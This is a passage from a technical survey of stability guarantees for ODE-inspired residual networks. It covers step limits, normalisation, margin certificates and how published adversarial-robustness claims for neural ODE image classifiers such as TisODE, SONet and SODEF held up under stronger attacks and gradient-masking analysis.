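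For Hamiltonian networks, the half-by-half update described earlier is the Verlet scheme. Applied to the rotation with ω = 1, it keeps y₁² + y₂² + hy₁y₂ constant rather than y₁² + y₂². The energy therefore fluctuates slightly without drifting, although Haber and Ruthotto say that these schemes preserve the Hamiltonian. At h = 0.1, a gap never grows by more than about 5%, however many layers there are. With nonlinear activations, leapfrog and Verlet cannot prevent growth that the differential equation allows.

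The table compares the schemes. The fourth column gives the change in the length of a gap after 1,000 steps of the rotation with h = 0.1 and ω = 1.

| Scheme | Step limit | Property preserved | Rotation after 1,000 steps | Work per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward Euler | 2/(L‖K‖²) | non-expansiveness of the symmetric layer | grows 145-fold | one evaluation |
| Heun | 2/(L‖K‖²) | the same | grows by 1.3% | two evaluations |
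| RK4 | 2/(L‖K‖²) | the same | changes by less than 0.001% | four evaluations |
| Implicit Euler | none | the same | shrinks 145-fold | a nonlinear solve |
| Implicit midpoint | none | the same, and length under linear rotation | does not change | a nonlinear solve |
| Leapfrog, Verlet | 2/‖K‖ (linear case) | reversibility and symplectic structure | stays within about 5% | one evaluation |

Sherry and colleagues tested whether the extra evaluations help. They trained three networks to remove noise from photographs, one each using forward Euler, Heun and RK4. Each network had ten blocks and 369,280 weights, and all three performed almost equally well. Most of their training runs took under four hours, but those with higher-order schemes took up to twelve. Sherry and colleagues suggest that accuracy along the path matters little because the task uses only the final features. Forward Euler therefore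 looks like the sensible default for a non-expansive network of this kind.

### Balancing contraction and expansion

Limiting the step in every layer is enough to make a network non-expansive, but a layer may expand distances if another contracts them enough. Celledoni and colleagues use this to make their networks more flexible. They pair a symmetric layer, whose step is h₁, with a layer y + h₂σ(Qy + q), using orthogonal weight matrices and an activation whose slope is always between 0.5 and 1. They bound the first layer's Lipschitz constant by √(1 − h₁ + h₁²) and the second's by 1 + h₂, and require the product of these bounds to be at most 1.

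The first bound is smallest at h₁ = 0.5, where it is 0.866, so h₂ can be at most 0.155. Dividing both layers into two smaller steps doubles these values. A sharper estimate, worked out here, allows a larger h₂ when the weight matrix is square and orthogonal. The symmetric layer then multiplies each independent part of a gap by a factor between 1 − h₁ and 1 − 0.5h₁. At h₁ = 0.5 its Lipschitz constant is therefore 0.75, and h₂ can be as large as 0.33. At h₁ = 1, the published bound allows no expansion, while the sharper one allows h₂ = 1.

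In a task that involved classifying points in the plane, networks that alternated the two layer types reached similar accuracy to those with only contractive layers, with a much smaller total time T. Across 100 training runs of ten-layer networks, the contractive networks had a median accuracy of 97.3% and a median T of 19.8, while the alternating networks had a median accuracy of 98% and a median T of 1.84. T is divided among the ten layers to give their steps, so a smaller T makes the step condition easier to meet.

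### Do trained networks follow their equation?

A step can be stable without being accurate. With K = [1, −1] and h = 1, one layer moves (1, 0) to (0, 1), whereas the differential equation moves it towards (0.5, 0.5) and never past that point, yet the layer is still non-expansive. The step limit therefore guarantees that the discrete network is non-expansive even if it approximates its equation poorly. Conversely, forward Euler with a tiny step follows a rotation closely for a while but amplifies the gap between any two inputs.

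Results proved only for the equation do need an accurate approximation. Thorpe and van Gennip study when training produces one. They give an n-layer network a step of 1/n and add a penalty to the training objective,

n Σ‖Kᵢ − Kᵢ₋₁‖²,

with a similar term for the biases and further terms that keep the weights bounded. If a single weight rises evenly from 0 to 1 over 100 layers, this penalty is about 1, and it stays near 1 as the number of layers grows. If the weight makes the same change in one jump, the penalty is 100 with 100 layers and 1,000 with 1,000. Abrupt changes thus become too expensive in deep networks, and the best weights approach continuous functions of depth, at least along a subsequence of network sizes.

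This theorem describes the weights that minimise the objective. Thorpe and van Gennip do not address how hard it is to find these weights, and their result about the outputs of trained networks also depends on a conjecture. If training does not include such a penalty, the results of Cohen and colleagues and of Sander and colleagues described at the start give no general reason to expect the trained network to follow the equation obtained by interpolating its weights.

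Ruthotto and Haber's networks are also far from the limit of many small steps. Their STL-10 networks take three steps of h = 1 at each image size. The training penalty uses the size of each change in the weights between layers instead of its square, so it favours weights that stay constant over several layers and then jump. Such weights can still define a differential equation, but three steps may not solve it accurately.

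Celledoni and colleagues avoid the need for smooth weights by giving each layer its own equation, with constant weights for a time h. Neighbouring layers can then have completely different weights. Each step must still be small enough for its layer's weights, which one can test by replacing the step with two steps of h/2 and comparing the outputs. For the filter of ones and a uniform image, a single step with h = 1 multiplies the brightness by −80, while the exact equation multiplies it by e^{−81}, which is practically zero.

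## What lies between a bound on features and a correct label?

The stability theorem compares two sets of features inside a residual block, but an attacker changes pixels to get a different label. Ruthotto and Haber's classifiers contain operations before, between and after the blocks, and most of these can enlarge a perturbation. Even a perturbation that never grows can change the label if the image is close to the boundary between two classes.

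### From pixels to scores

In Ruthotto and Haber's network for STL-10, an opening layer turns the three colour channels into 16 with a 3 × 3 convolution, a normalisation step and ReLU. Four residual blocks follow, each with three symmetric layers. Between blocks, a connecting layer doubles the number of channels with a 1 × 1 convolution, which applies the same weight matrix at every pixel. The layer then normalises the result, applies ReLU and averages each 2 × 2 group of pixels. After the last block, the network averages each channel over the whole image, and a linear classifier with weight matrix W turns the 128 averages into ten scores.

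The table shows which parts Theorem 1 covers and how much each part can enlarge a perturbation in the ℓ2 norm. Here g is the largest factor by which a normalisation step with fixed factors scales any channel. ReLU never increases the distance between two points, so it adds no factor.

| Part | Does Theorem 1 cover it? | Largest stretch |
|---|---|---|
| Opening layer | no | g‖K‖ for its convolution K |
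| Symmetric layers | yes, in continuous time and without normalisation | 1, if the time step is small enough |
| Connecting layers | no | ½g‖K‖ |
| Average over a 12 × 12 image | no | 1/12 |
| Linear classifier | no | ‖W‖ |

Averaging four neighbouring pixels multiplies the length of a change by at most ½. If all four pixels change by δ, the change has length 2δ before averaging and δ after it. Any other pattern of change shrinks more. The same calculation gives a factor of 1/12 for averaging 144 pixels. Zhang and Schaeffer prove only that averaging does not stretch distances, which is enough for their purpose.

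The product of the factors bounds the whole network. Suppose that the opening layer has a constant of 4, each of the three connecting layers 1.5, and the classifier 5. If the symmetric layers contribute 1 each, the product is

4 × 1.5³ × (1/12) × 5 ≈ 5.6.

These values are invented, but they illustrate how much the theorem lowers the bound. For a general residual layer, the bound is 1 plus the Lipschitz constant of the added change, as Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) show in their survey *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*. If that bound were 1.5 for each of the 12 residual layers, the product would be about 730. Stability therefore stops the bound from growing with the depth of the blocks, but whether the bound is small still depends on the other layers.

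A large factor can be harmless. If an opening layer copies one colour channel into all 16 new channels, every change in that colour becomes four times as long. This applies to differences between images as well as to perturbations, so the images are no harder to tell apart. Averaging shrinks perturbations, but it also shrinks some of the differences the classifier needs. The constants are informative only when compared with the gap between the final scores.

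### When normalisation preserves the proof

Normalisation rescales features so that they keep a similar size throughout the network. When Zhang and Schaeffer ran a standard residual network without it, the norm of the features grew about tenfold every three or four residual layers. Ruthotto and Haber prove Theorem 1 without normalisation and state that the proof "extends straightforwardly" to a normalisation layer with scaling and bias, but whether it does depends on the kind of scaling.

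Suppose the layer multiplies each hidden unit's input u by a fixed factor s and adds a fixed number c before applying σ. The activation is then σ(su + c). If s is positive, this is still a non-decreasing function of u, and the proof works as before. The time step may need to be smaller, because the largest slope is now s times as large.

If s is negative, the new activation is a decreasing function and the sign in the proof reverses. For example, with one feature, K = 1, s = −1 and ReLU, two negative feature values each follow dy/dt = y and move apart. Ruthotto and Haber train a scaling factor for each channel and mention no restriction on its sign.

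Zhang and Schaeffer use batch normalisation in the opening and connecting layers. It subtracts a mean from each channel and divides the result by a standard deviation. During training, both statistics are computed from a batch of images, so the features of one image depend on the other images in the batch. After training, the network normally uses stored averages instead, which makes the operation a fixed scaling and shift. Zhang and Schaeffer treat the statistics as constants and absorb them into the weights, replacing the convolution matrix A with γA/s, where γ is a trained scale and s is the standard deviation.

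A penalty on the size of A does not directly limit γA/s, the matrix that acts on the features. If training halves every entry of A, the standard deviation s of its output also halves, and γA/s stays the same.

Zhang and Schaeffer use a second batch normalisation in their symmetric layers and fix its usually trainable scale and shift at 1 and 0 to keep the correct sign. If this normalisation follows the transposed convolution, as in standard residual networks, it still divides each channel by a different standard deviation. This multiplies the Jacobian on the left by a diagonal matrix, so the Jacobian is no longer symmetric. In a calculation for this report, with K = [1, −1], an active ReLU, and factors of 1 and 0.1 on the two features, the logarithmic norm rises from 0 to 0.16. Keeping the correct sign is therefore not enough to preserve M = 1 in the Euclidean norm.

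### Scaling that depends on the features

Inside the residual blocks, Ruthotto and Haber base their normalisation on total variation, a measure of how much an image varies between neighbouring pixels. It turns the values u of all channels at one pixel into u/√(‖u‖² + 0.001). The scaling factor depends on u, so the argument for fixed factors does not apply. However, the normalised value is the gradient of the convex function √(‖u‖² + 0.001). If no activation follows, the layer multiplies this gradient by −Kᵀ and so moves features down a convex potential, and the proof for convex potentials gives M = 1. With a single channel, M = 1 also holds when a ReLU follows.

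With several channels, ReLU can break the proof, as an example constructed here shows. Take two channels at one pixel, let K be the identity and omit the trained scale and bias. Normalisation turns (1, −1) into about (0.707, −0.707) and (1.5, −2) into (0.6, −0.8). ReLU then leaves (0.707, 0) and (0.6, 0). The first channel was larger in the second vector but is smaller after normalisation, because the second channel has increased the length by which the layer divides. The inner product in the proof is

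(0.5)(−0.107) + (−1)(0) ≈ −0.054,

whereas the proof requires a number that is at least zero. The distance between the two solutions rises from 1.118 at the start to about 1.136 at t = 1. This growth is small, but it rules out M = 1 for the layer that the experiments used.

The normalisation's slope of about 32 near zero amplifies small perturbations as well as reducing the permitted time step. If all channels at a pixel are zero and a perturbation changes one of them by 0.01, its normalised value becomes 0.30. If u has length 1, the same change alters the normalised vector by at most about 0.01. A filter that computes differences returns values near zero wherever the image is smooth, so this amplification can occur there.

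The constant 0.001 at least keeps the factor finite. Luo and colleagues show that layer normalisation, a related operation common in language models, has no finite Lipschitz constant if it divides by the standard deviation without such a constant. One replacement they describe, CenterNorm, subtracts the mean without dividing by the standard deviation. Before any trained scaling, its Lipschitz constant for d features is d/(d − 1), which is close to 1 when d is large.

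### Zhang and Schaeffer's bounds for complete networks

Zhang and Schaeffer follow two inputs through a whole classifier. The network has an opening convolution, three groups of residual layers with a pooling layer between groups, an average over the image and a linear classifier. The two versions they analyse are ResNet-S, which has symmetric layers, and ResNet-D, in which every entry of the second weight matrix in each residual layer is non-negative.

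For ResNet-S, they assume that the opening convolution and the classifier each have a spectral norm of at most 1, and that the matrix in every symmetric layer has a norm of at most √2. The last condition is the limit h ≤ 2/(L‖K‖²) with h = 1 and L = 1. The distance between the two outputs is then at most

(1 + ‖A₁‖)(1 + ‖A₂‖)

times the distance between the inputs, where A₁ and A₂ are the convolutions in the two pooling layers. Each pooling layer has its own shortcut, which averages the features and subtracts the output of a convolution and ReLU, so its bound is 1 plus a norm. If A₁ and A₂ both have norm 1, the network can stretch a perturbation by a factor of at most 4. If both have norm 3, the bound is 16. Adding symmetric layers does not change it.

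The corresponding bound for ResNet-D contains a factor 1 + ‖K₁‖‖K₂‖ for every residual layer. The deepest version that Zhang and Schaeffer trained has 34 of these layers. Together they would contribute a factor of about 26 if each product of norms were 0.1, and about 17 billion if each were 1. Yet the bound on the largest feature in ResNet-D depends only on the size of the input and the biases. As with the energy-conserving networks, bounding each set of features does not keep two sets close together.

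Both results depend on the norms of the trained weights, including any scaling from batch normalisation. Zhang and Schaeffer add a penalty on squared weights to the training objective, which discourages large weights but does not enforce the limits of 1 and √2. Applying the bound of 4 or 16 to a trained network therefore requires measuring its norms first.

### The margin condition

The classifier chooses the label with the highest score. Let s be the scores for the original image, s̃ those for the perturbed image and c the correct class. The margin m is s_c minus the highest other score. Suppose the whole network, from pixels to scores, has Lipschitz constant L, and the perturbation has ℓ2 norm at most ε.

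For any other class j, let e be the vector with 1 in position c, −1 in position j and zeros elsewhere. The lead of c over j then falls by

(s_c − s_j) − (s̃_c − s̃_j) = e·(s − s̃).

The vector e has length √2, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality this fall is at most √2‖s − s̃‖, which is at most √2Lε. The lead was at least m to begin with. It is therefore still positive after the perturbation if

m > √2Lε,

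and because this holds for every j, the label cannot change. Meunier and colleagues use this condition and credit it to Tsuzuku and colleagues. The √2 covers the worst case, in which the perturbation lowers s_c and raises s_j by equal amounts.

Dividing the margin by √2·L gives a radius within which no perturbation can change the label. With a margin of 1 and L = 5.6, as in the invented network above, the radius is 0.13. A large margin by itself is not evidence of robustness, because multiplying all scores by 100 multiplies both the margin and L by 100 and leaves the radius unchanged.

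Most classifiers finish with softmax, which turns scores into probabilities without changing their order. The condition could use these probabilities instead of the scores, but this usually loses information. Luo and colleagues give the Lipschitz constant of softmax as ½, correcting a published value of 1. With this constant, the radius would be at most √2/L even for an image whose scores are very far apart, because a margin between probabilities cannot exceed 1.

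### A label that changes when M = 1

The network with K = [1, −1] and ReLU, which keeps y₁ + y₂ constant, shows why the margin is necessary. Let class A have the score y₁ + y₂ and class B the constant score 1. The initial features (1, 0.02) become (0.576, 0.444) at T = 1, so class A wins by 1.02 to 1. If a perturbation subtracts 0.02 from each initial feature, the final features are (0.556, 0.424), and class B wins by 1 to 0.98.

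The perturbation has length 0.028 at both the start and the end, so the network has not amplified it, but the margin was only 0.02. The classifier's weight matrix has norm √2, so the margin condition gives a radius of 0.02/(√2 × √2) = 0.01. The smallest perturbation that reaches the boundary has length 0.014. Replacing √2‖W‖ with the length of the difference between the two classes' weight vectors gives this value exactly.

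Even strong contraction does not guarantee that a small perturbation leaves the label unchanged. For example, suppose a classifier has a single feature y and gives its two classes the scores y and −y, so the label is the sign of y. Under dy/dt = −y, inputs of 0.01 and −0.01 both shrink towards zero but never cross it, so they keep different labels. Under dy/dt = y − y³, which has stable equilibria at 1 and −1, the same inputs end near 1 and −1. Both equations preserve the sign of every input, so the two classifiers label every input identically and are equally robust.

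For the input 0.01, the true radius is 0.01 under both equations, but the margin condition guarantees very different radii. At T = 10, the contracting equation has shrunk the margin to less than one millionth and L by the same factor, so the guaranteed radius is exactly 0.01. The other equation gives a margin of almost 2, but it stretches small gaps near zero by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so the guaranteed radius is only 0.000045.

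For the input 0.5, the true radius is 0.5, but the guaranteed radius for the equation with two equilibria is still only 0.000045. The global constant reflects the equation's behaviour near zero, away from this input. Stable equilibria protect an input far from the boundary but not one at 0.01, and a single global constant cannot capture that difference.

### Converting between norms

The theorem and the margin condition above both use Euclidean length, whereas many attacks limit the largest change to any one number. A colour image in CIFAR-10 has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. If each lies between 0 and 1 and an attacker may change each by 8/255, the ℓ2 length of the change can reach

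(8/255) × √3,072 ≈ 1.74.

Certificates for ℓ2 perturbations often use a radius of 36/255, or 0.14, which is about twelve times smaller than 1.74. For a network with L = 4, the required margin is 0.80 at a radius of 0.14 and 9.8 at a radius of 1.74. An ℓ2 radius of 36/255 guarantees protection only against ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.65/255, which is less than one step of the 256-level colour scale. It also covers some changes that the ℓ∞ limit forbids, such as a change of 36/255 to a single input value. Results in the two norms are therefore not directly comparable.

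The conversion gets worse as images grow. An STL-10 image has 27,648 numbers, so changing each by 8/255 gives a perturbation of Euclidean length 5.2. Bounding the network in the ℓ∞ norm from the start avoids the conversion. Luo and colleagues prove a margin condition for every p-norm, in which the factor √2 becomes 2^{1−1/p}. For ℓ∞ the factor is 2, and both the perturbation and the Lipschitz constant must be measured in that norm. Theorem 1 does not provide an ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant.

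### Random noise and worst-case changes

Zhang and Schaeffer tested their networks by adding random noise to the test images. Their deepest ResNet-S classified 89.0% of the original CIFAR-10 images correctly, 85.7% with noise of standard deviation 0.02, and 59.9% with noise of standard deviation 0.05. They also added one fixed image of a ship at reduced strength. Accuracy was 83.6% with the ship at a quarter of its original strength and 34.1% at three quarters. Neither test involved searching for the change that would most reduce a particular network's accuracy.

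A linear approximation shows how much the direction of a perturbation matters. Suppose that near some image, the lead of the correct class changes in proportion to the perturbation, with gradient v. Independent noise with standard deviation σ in each of the image's n numbers has a typical length of σ√n, but it changes the lead by only about σ‖v‖, because most of it is perpendicular to v. A perturbation of the same length in the direction of −v reduces the lead by σ√n‖v‖. For CIFAR-10, √n is about 55. Noise with σ = 0.05 has a typical length of 2.8, but in this approximation a change of length 0.05 in the direction of −v has as large an effect.

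The Lipschitz constant limits the worst case, so accuracy under random noise is a poor test of it. In Zhang and Schaeffer's results, ResNet-S has a stronger sensitivity bound than ResNet-D but was not always more accurate. With nine layers in the first group and σ = 0.05, ResNet-S reached 55.8% on CIFAR-10, compared with 63.8% for ResNet-D. On CIFAR-100, ResNet-S was ahead by 31.7% to 23.1%. ResNet-D also had about twice as many weights, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

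### How much do layer-by-layer bounds give away?

The product of a network's layer constants can be far above its true Lipschitz constant, and forcing the product to be small can prevent the network from computing useful functions. The function |x| illustrates both problems. Its Lipschitz constant is 1, and a network with two hidden units can compute it as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The input weights are 1 and −1, and the output weights are both 1, so each layer has norm √2 and the product is 2.

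No other choice of weights in a ReLU network with one hidden layer does better, by an argument worked out here. For large positive x, only units with positive input weights respond to changes in x, and for large negative x, only those with negative input weights do. Let a and a′ be the lengths of the input and output weight vectors for the positive group, and b and b′ those for the negative group. The slope must be 1 on the right and −1 on the left, which requires aa′ ≥ 1 and bb′ ≥ 1. The product of the two layer norms is then

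√(a² + b²) × √(a′² + b′²) ≥ aa′ + bb′ ≥ 2.

A certificate based on this product therefore gives at most half the radius the true constant would allow. If ten such networks run in sequence, the product is at least 1,024, although the constant of the whole sequence is still at most 1. If training instead forces each product down to 1, the network can compute at most |x|/2, which halves the slopes that separate the classes.

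Luo and colleagues describe a more general explanation from Anil, Lucas and Grosse. A network with limited layer norms can remain expressive only if each layer preserves the length of the gradient, and ReLU does so only for positive inputs. Anil, Lucas and Grosse instead use an activation that sorts small groups of hidden units by size. With groups of two, input weights of 1/√2 and −1/√2, and suitable output weights of the same size, a network computes |x| with a product of layer norms of exactly 1. However, sorting is not monotone in the sense of Theorem 1. It sends (2, 0) to (0, 2) and leaves (0, 1) unchanged, which makes the inner product in the proof −1. The guarantee would therefore not hold for a symmetric layer that used this activation.

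The symmetric layer can avoid the problem without a new activation. With one feature, K = −√2, no bias, ReLU and h = 1, it computes

y + √2 ReLU(−√2y) = |y|.

This is the largest step the theory allows, and the proven Lipschitz constant is still 1. The general bound for residual layers would give 3, because it does not account for the added change pulling points together. With h = ½ the same layer computes ReLU(y), so a stricter limit on the step would prevent a single layer of this kind from computing |y|.

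Another response is to calculate a tighter constant for an existing network. Finding the exact constant is NP-hard in general, meaning no known method is efficient for all networks, so most methods compute an upper bound or an estimate. Luo and colleagues describe LipSDP, which uses convex optimisation to exploit the limited slopes of the activations, and LipMIP, which can find exact constants for small ReLU networks in the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms. CLEVER samples gradients around an image and works for larger networks, but its result is an estimate and proves nothing about points it did not sample.

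Some of these methods can also restrict the calculation to a region around one input, which would fix the poor result for dy/dt = y − y³. For inputs between 0.01 and 0.99, the equation shrinks small gaps by a factor of at least 480 at T = 10. The margin for the input 0.5 is almost 2, so this local constant guarantees the label for every change up to 0.49, whereas the global constant guaranteed it only for changes up to 0.000045.

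## Did networks with stability proofs withstand strong attacks?

The margin condition turns a bound on a whole network into a guarantee about its labels, but most researchers who built classifiers on stability arguments tested them with attacks instead of computing such a bound. Between 2019 and 2021, several groups reported high accuracy under attack without the usual loss of accuracy on clean images. When the designers or others attacked some of these networks more carefully, most or all of the advantage disappeared.

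### How attacks measure robustness

For each test image, an attack searches the permitted perturbations for one that changes the network's label. Robust accuracy is the share of images that the network still classifies correctly after the attack. A search can fail because no such perturbation exists or because the attack missed one. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, therefore describe the result as an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. If several attacks give different figures, the lowest is closest to the true value.

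Most attacks use gradients. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes how the training loss depends on each pixel, then changes every pixel by the maximum amount in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of this kind and returns to the permitted range after each one. The Carlini–Wagner attack (CW) also uses gradients, but of a loss based on differences between the class scores. SPSA needs no gradients and estimates a useful direction from the network's outputs for slightly altered images. A transfer attack computes perturbations on one network and applies them to another. AutoAttack, a standard test, combines three gradient-based attacks with one called Square, which uses only the network's outputs.

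Gradient-based attacks can fail because of gradient masking, in which a defence hides useful gradients but leaves the harmful perturbations in place. One sign of masking is that measured accuracy rises with the limit on perturbation size. True robust accuracy never does, because an attacker allowed larger changes can still make all the smaller ones. Another sign is that a gradient-free attack does better than a good gradient-based one, even though an attacker with gradients could ignore them.

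### Neural ODEs and TisODE

Yan, Du and colleagues (2019), in *On Robustness of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, compared neural ODEs with ordinary convolutional networks of about the same size. They solved the equation by forward Euler with a fixed step of 0.1 and scored only images that the network classified correctly before the attack. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the neural ODE kept 42.1% accuracy under FGSM with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, and the convolutional network kept 24.0%. After further training on images with random noise, the neural ODE kept 13.0% under PGD with the same limit on changes, and the convolutional network kept 0%. On a ten-class set of larger photographs, the noise-trained neural ODE led by only about one percentage point under PGD.

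Yan and colleagues attributed the advantage to the fact that two solutions of a differential equation never meet. With one feature, a solution that starts between two others stays between them. But the outer two can move apart, as they do under dy/dt = y − y³ on either side of zero, and the middle one can then move a long way too. With several features, solutions can pass around each other, so one that starts between two others need not stay there.

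The improved design, TisODE, uses the same weights at all times and penalises any movement of the features after the final time T. If the perturbed features lie further along the path of the original features, both outputs lie on that path, and the penalty keeps them close. With many features, however, most perturbations lead off the path, and the argument does not cover them.

TisODE did poorly in later tests. In *Stable Neural ODE with Lyapunov-Stable Equilibrium Points for Defending Against Adversarial Attacks*, Kang, Ding and colleagues (2021) ran AutoAttack on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with perturbations of ℓ2 length up to 0.5. TisODE kept 4.06% accuracy, a plain neural ODE 1.33%, and the same classifier without an ODE layer 0%. Kang and colleagues were promoting a competing design and used a different solver, but low robust accuracy is more convincing than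 high robust accuracy because every successful attack is a demonstrated error.

In *Ortho-ODE*, Purohit (2023) used orthogonal convolutions to limit the Lipschitz constant of the right-hand side and found no clear gain over TisODE. With a constant of 1 and T = 1, the Grönwall bound still allows a perturbation to grow by a factor of e, or about 2.7. In the published MNIST results, the plain neural ODE scored 49.1% under FGSM with changes of up to 5/255 (about 0.02), but 64.9% under PGD with changes of up to 0.2. If both sizes use the same pixel scale, the larger limit includes every perturbation allowed by the smaller one, so true robust accuracy at 0.2 is at most 49.1%, and PGD missed many perturbations that the weaker FGSM attack had found.

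### SONet: the theorem

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients*, proposed a network with a stability theorem and then showed that its apparent robustness was misleading. Each block of their SONet has two sets of features, y and z, which follow

dy/dt = σ(−Kᵀz − γy) and dz/dt = σ(Ky − γz).

The number γ sets the damping. In most blocks, z starts equal to y, and the block's output is z at the final time. If u contains both sets of features, the block becomes du/dt = σ((A − γI)u), where A is antisymmetric, so it is a version of Haber and Ruthotto's antisymmetric network.

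The theorem assumes that σ is strictly increasing and γ is small but positive. It states that for every tolerance δ there is a radius ε such that, for every final time, block inputs less than ε apart give outputs less than δ apart. Unlike the stability inequality, this does not require the output distance to be proportional to the input distance.

Huang and colleagues first argue that all eigenvalues of the Jacobian have negative real parts, which is true because A is antisymmetric and γ is positive. From this they conclude that

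‖u(t)‖ ≤ ‖u(0)‖.

This step is invalid because a solution can grow temporarily even when the eigenvalues have negative real parts. The inequality also concerns the size of one solution, but the theorem compares two solutions.

A small example worked out for this report shows that the inequality can be false. The example has one feature in each half, K = 1, tanh activation and no damping (γ = 0), so ln cosh y + ln cosh z stays constant over time. A solution that starts at (2, 2), with length 2.83, reaches (0, 3.34) after about two units of time. A small enough positive γ changes this path only slightly, so the length still grows.

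A different argument, also worked out here, proves a weaker form of the theorem for tanh with positive damping γ. Let v = (A − γI)u be the input to the activation. The sum of ln cosh vᵢ decreases at a rate of γ‖tanh(v)‖², so every solution tends to u = 0. Any two solutions that start close enough together therefore stay close, but how close they must start depends on the starting point and on γ. Neither this argument nor the published theorem gives a value for that distance, so neither can certify that a perturbed input keeps its label.

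Huang and colleagues set the damping γ to zero in their experiments, so the theorem did not apply to their trained networks. Without damping, the sum is constant and solutions need not converge. The one-feature example above is the network in which Galimberti and colleagues proved that neighbouring solutions drift apart, so the theorem's conclusion is false there. But the missing damping does not by itself explain how easily the trained networks failed, because the drift is slow when the weights are moderate and the blocks run only until t = 1.

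### SONet: the attacks

Huang and colleagues tested the full SONet and SOBlock, a ten-layer residual network with only its first convolution replaced by the stable block. The experiments used CIFAR-10, and the attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.031, about 8/255. Both networks were trained on unperturbed images and compared with a residual network trained by TRADES, which also uses adversarial examples during training. The table gives accuracy for the 64-channel versions, with the TRADES setting that puts more weight on robustness.

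| Test | SONet | SOBlock | Residual network with TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 89.36% | 91.57% | 76.29% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 61.62% | 62.35% | 45.24% |
| PGD, 1,000 steps | 24.25% | 55.43% | 44.70% |
| CW | 11.20% | 0% | 39.77% |
| SPSA | 15.10% | 11.68% | 65.97% |

Under PGD alone, SOBlock looks better than adversarial training on both clean and attacked images, but CW reduces SOBlock's accuracy to zero. SOBlock still had 55.43% accuracy after 1,000 steps of PGD, so that test would not have revealed the weakness.

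SPSA, an attack that does not use the network's gradients, shows the same problem. It is much weaker than PGD against the TRADES network, as expected, but far stronger than PGD against SOBlock. SOBlock's high score under PGD was also suspicious because its later layers are those of an ordinary residual network, which has no stability theorem.

Huang and colleagues then varied the solver, using a larger, 34-layer base network. SOBlock with forward Euler and a fixed step of 1 classified 94.41% of clean images correctly but none under 20-step PGD. A fourth-order Runge–Kutta scheme with the same fixed step scored 92.06% on clean images and 0% under PGD. DOPRI5, a solver that adjusts its step size, scored 94.22% and 71.20%. Similarly, a plain neural ODE without the antisymmetric structure scored 0% under PGD with both fixed-step solvers and 42.69% with DOPRI5.

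These fixed-step results do not test the differential equation itself, because forward Euler amplifies rotations at every step size and a step of 1 is large. That objection does not apply to the CW and SPSA attacks, which Huang and colleagues ran on networks that used the DOPRI5 solver. But they set the solver's error tolerance to 0.1, so these networks may also have followed their equations only roughly. The experiments show that the networks were not robust, but not how an accurately solved, damped version would have performed.

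### How adaptive step sizes mask gradients

DOPRI5 computes a fourth-order and a fifth-order solution at each step and uses the difference between them to estimate the error. If the estimate is too large, it rejects the step and tries again with a smaller one. Otherwise it accepts the step and uses the estimate to choose the size of the next. The step sizes therefore depend on the input image and change as an attack alters the pixels.

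Huang and colleagues recorded how the solver's first step changed when PGD attacked a plain neural ODE. With a tolerance of 0.1, the first step ended at t = 0.262 after one iteration of PGD and at t = 0.244 after 1,000. With a tolerance of 0.001, the end of the first step moved only from 0.097 to 0.094, but the number of steps rose from three to four.

A much simpler solver shows why this matters. Suppose it solves dy/dt = −y from t = 0 to t = 1 in two forward Euler steps, of lengths s and 1 − s. The output is s(1 − s) times the input. Moving s from 0.262 to 0.244 lowers the output by about 5% even if the input stays the same. A gradient computed with s held fixed leaves out this effect. The output can also jump when the solver adds or drops a step, and a gradient computed on one side of the jump does not reflect it.

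Huang and colleagues conclude that adaptive steps disturb the gradients that PGD needs, and that a looser tolerance disturbs them more. With DOPRI5, SOBlock's accuracy under 20-step PGD was indeed higher at a tolerance of 0.1 (71.20%) than at 0.001 (63.87%). But with Bosh3, a third-order adaptive solver, accuracy was highest at the middle tolerance of 0.01.

The explanation is incomplete, because CW also computes gradients through DOPRI5 and still reduced SOBlock's accuracy to zero. Those gradients must have contained usable information. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference between CW and PGD to the loss function, since CW's loss is less sensitive to these disturbances than the training loss that PGD follows. The solver and the loss together seem to cause the masking, and changing either was enough to break the defence.

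### SODEF: a stable equilibrium for each class

In SODEF, Kang and colleagues placed a neural ODE after an existing feature extractor and trained it to have Lyapunov-stable equilibria, by which they mean points that attract all sufficiently close solutions. If an image's features start near such a point, the equation should remove a small perturbation before the features reach the final classifier.

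The training objective has three additional penalties, all evaluated at the features that enter the ODE:

- the speed of the features, so that they start close to an equilibrium
- diagonal entries of the Jacobian that are not negative
- diagonal entries whose absolute value does not exceed the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in the row

If each diagonal entry of a Jacobian is negative and larger in magnitude than the sum of the magnitudes of the other entries in its row, all the eigenvalues have negative real parts. Kang and colleagues also fix the final classifier so that its ten class vectors are as far apart in angle as possible, with a cosine of −1/9 between any two.

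The row condition is equivalent to a negative ℓ∞ logarithmic norm. If it held everywhere by a uniform margin, all solutions would converge to a single equilibrium and the network could not distinguish the classes. It can therefore hold only in certain regions, and if a perturbation moves an image's features into another class's region, they will converge to the wrong equilibrium. The penalties also apply only on average over the training images.

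Kang and colleagues prove that features filling an open region cannot all be stable equilibria. If they were, the features would not move anywhere in that region, so the Jacobian there would be zero instead of having eigenvalues with negative real parts. They prove instead that, under mild conditions, suitable equations exist with at least one stable equilibrium among the features of each class. The theorem does not give the size of the region that each equilibrium attracts, and the feature extractor can enlarge a perturbation before it reaches the ODE.

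In their main comparison, Kang and colleagues added SODEF to a classifier trained with TRADES. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack rose from 53.69% to 57.76% when each pixel could change by up to 8/255, and from 59.42% to 67.75% when the perturbation could have an ℓ2 length of up to 0.5. Accuracy on clean images fell by 0.3 points.

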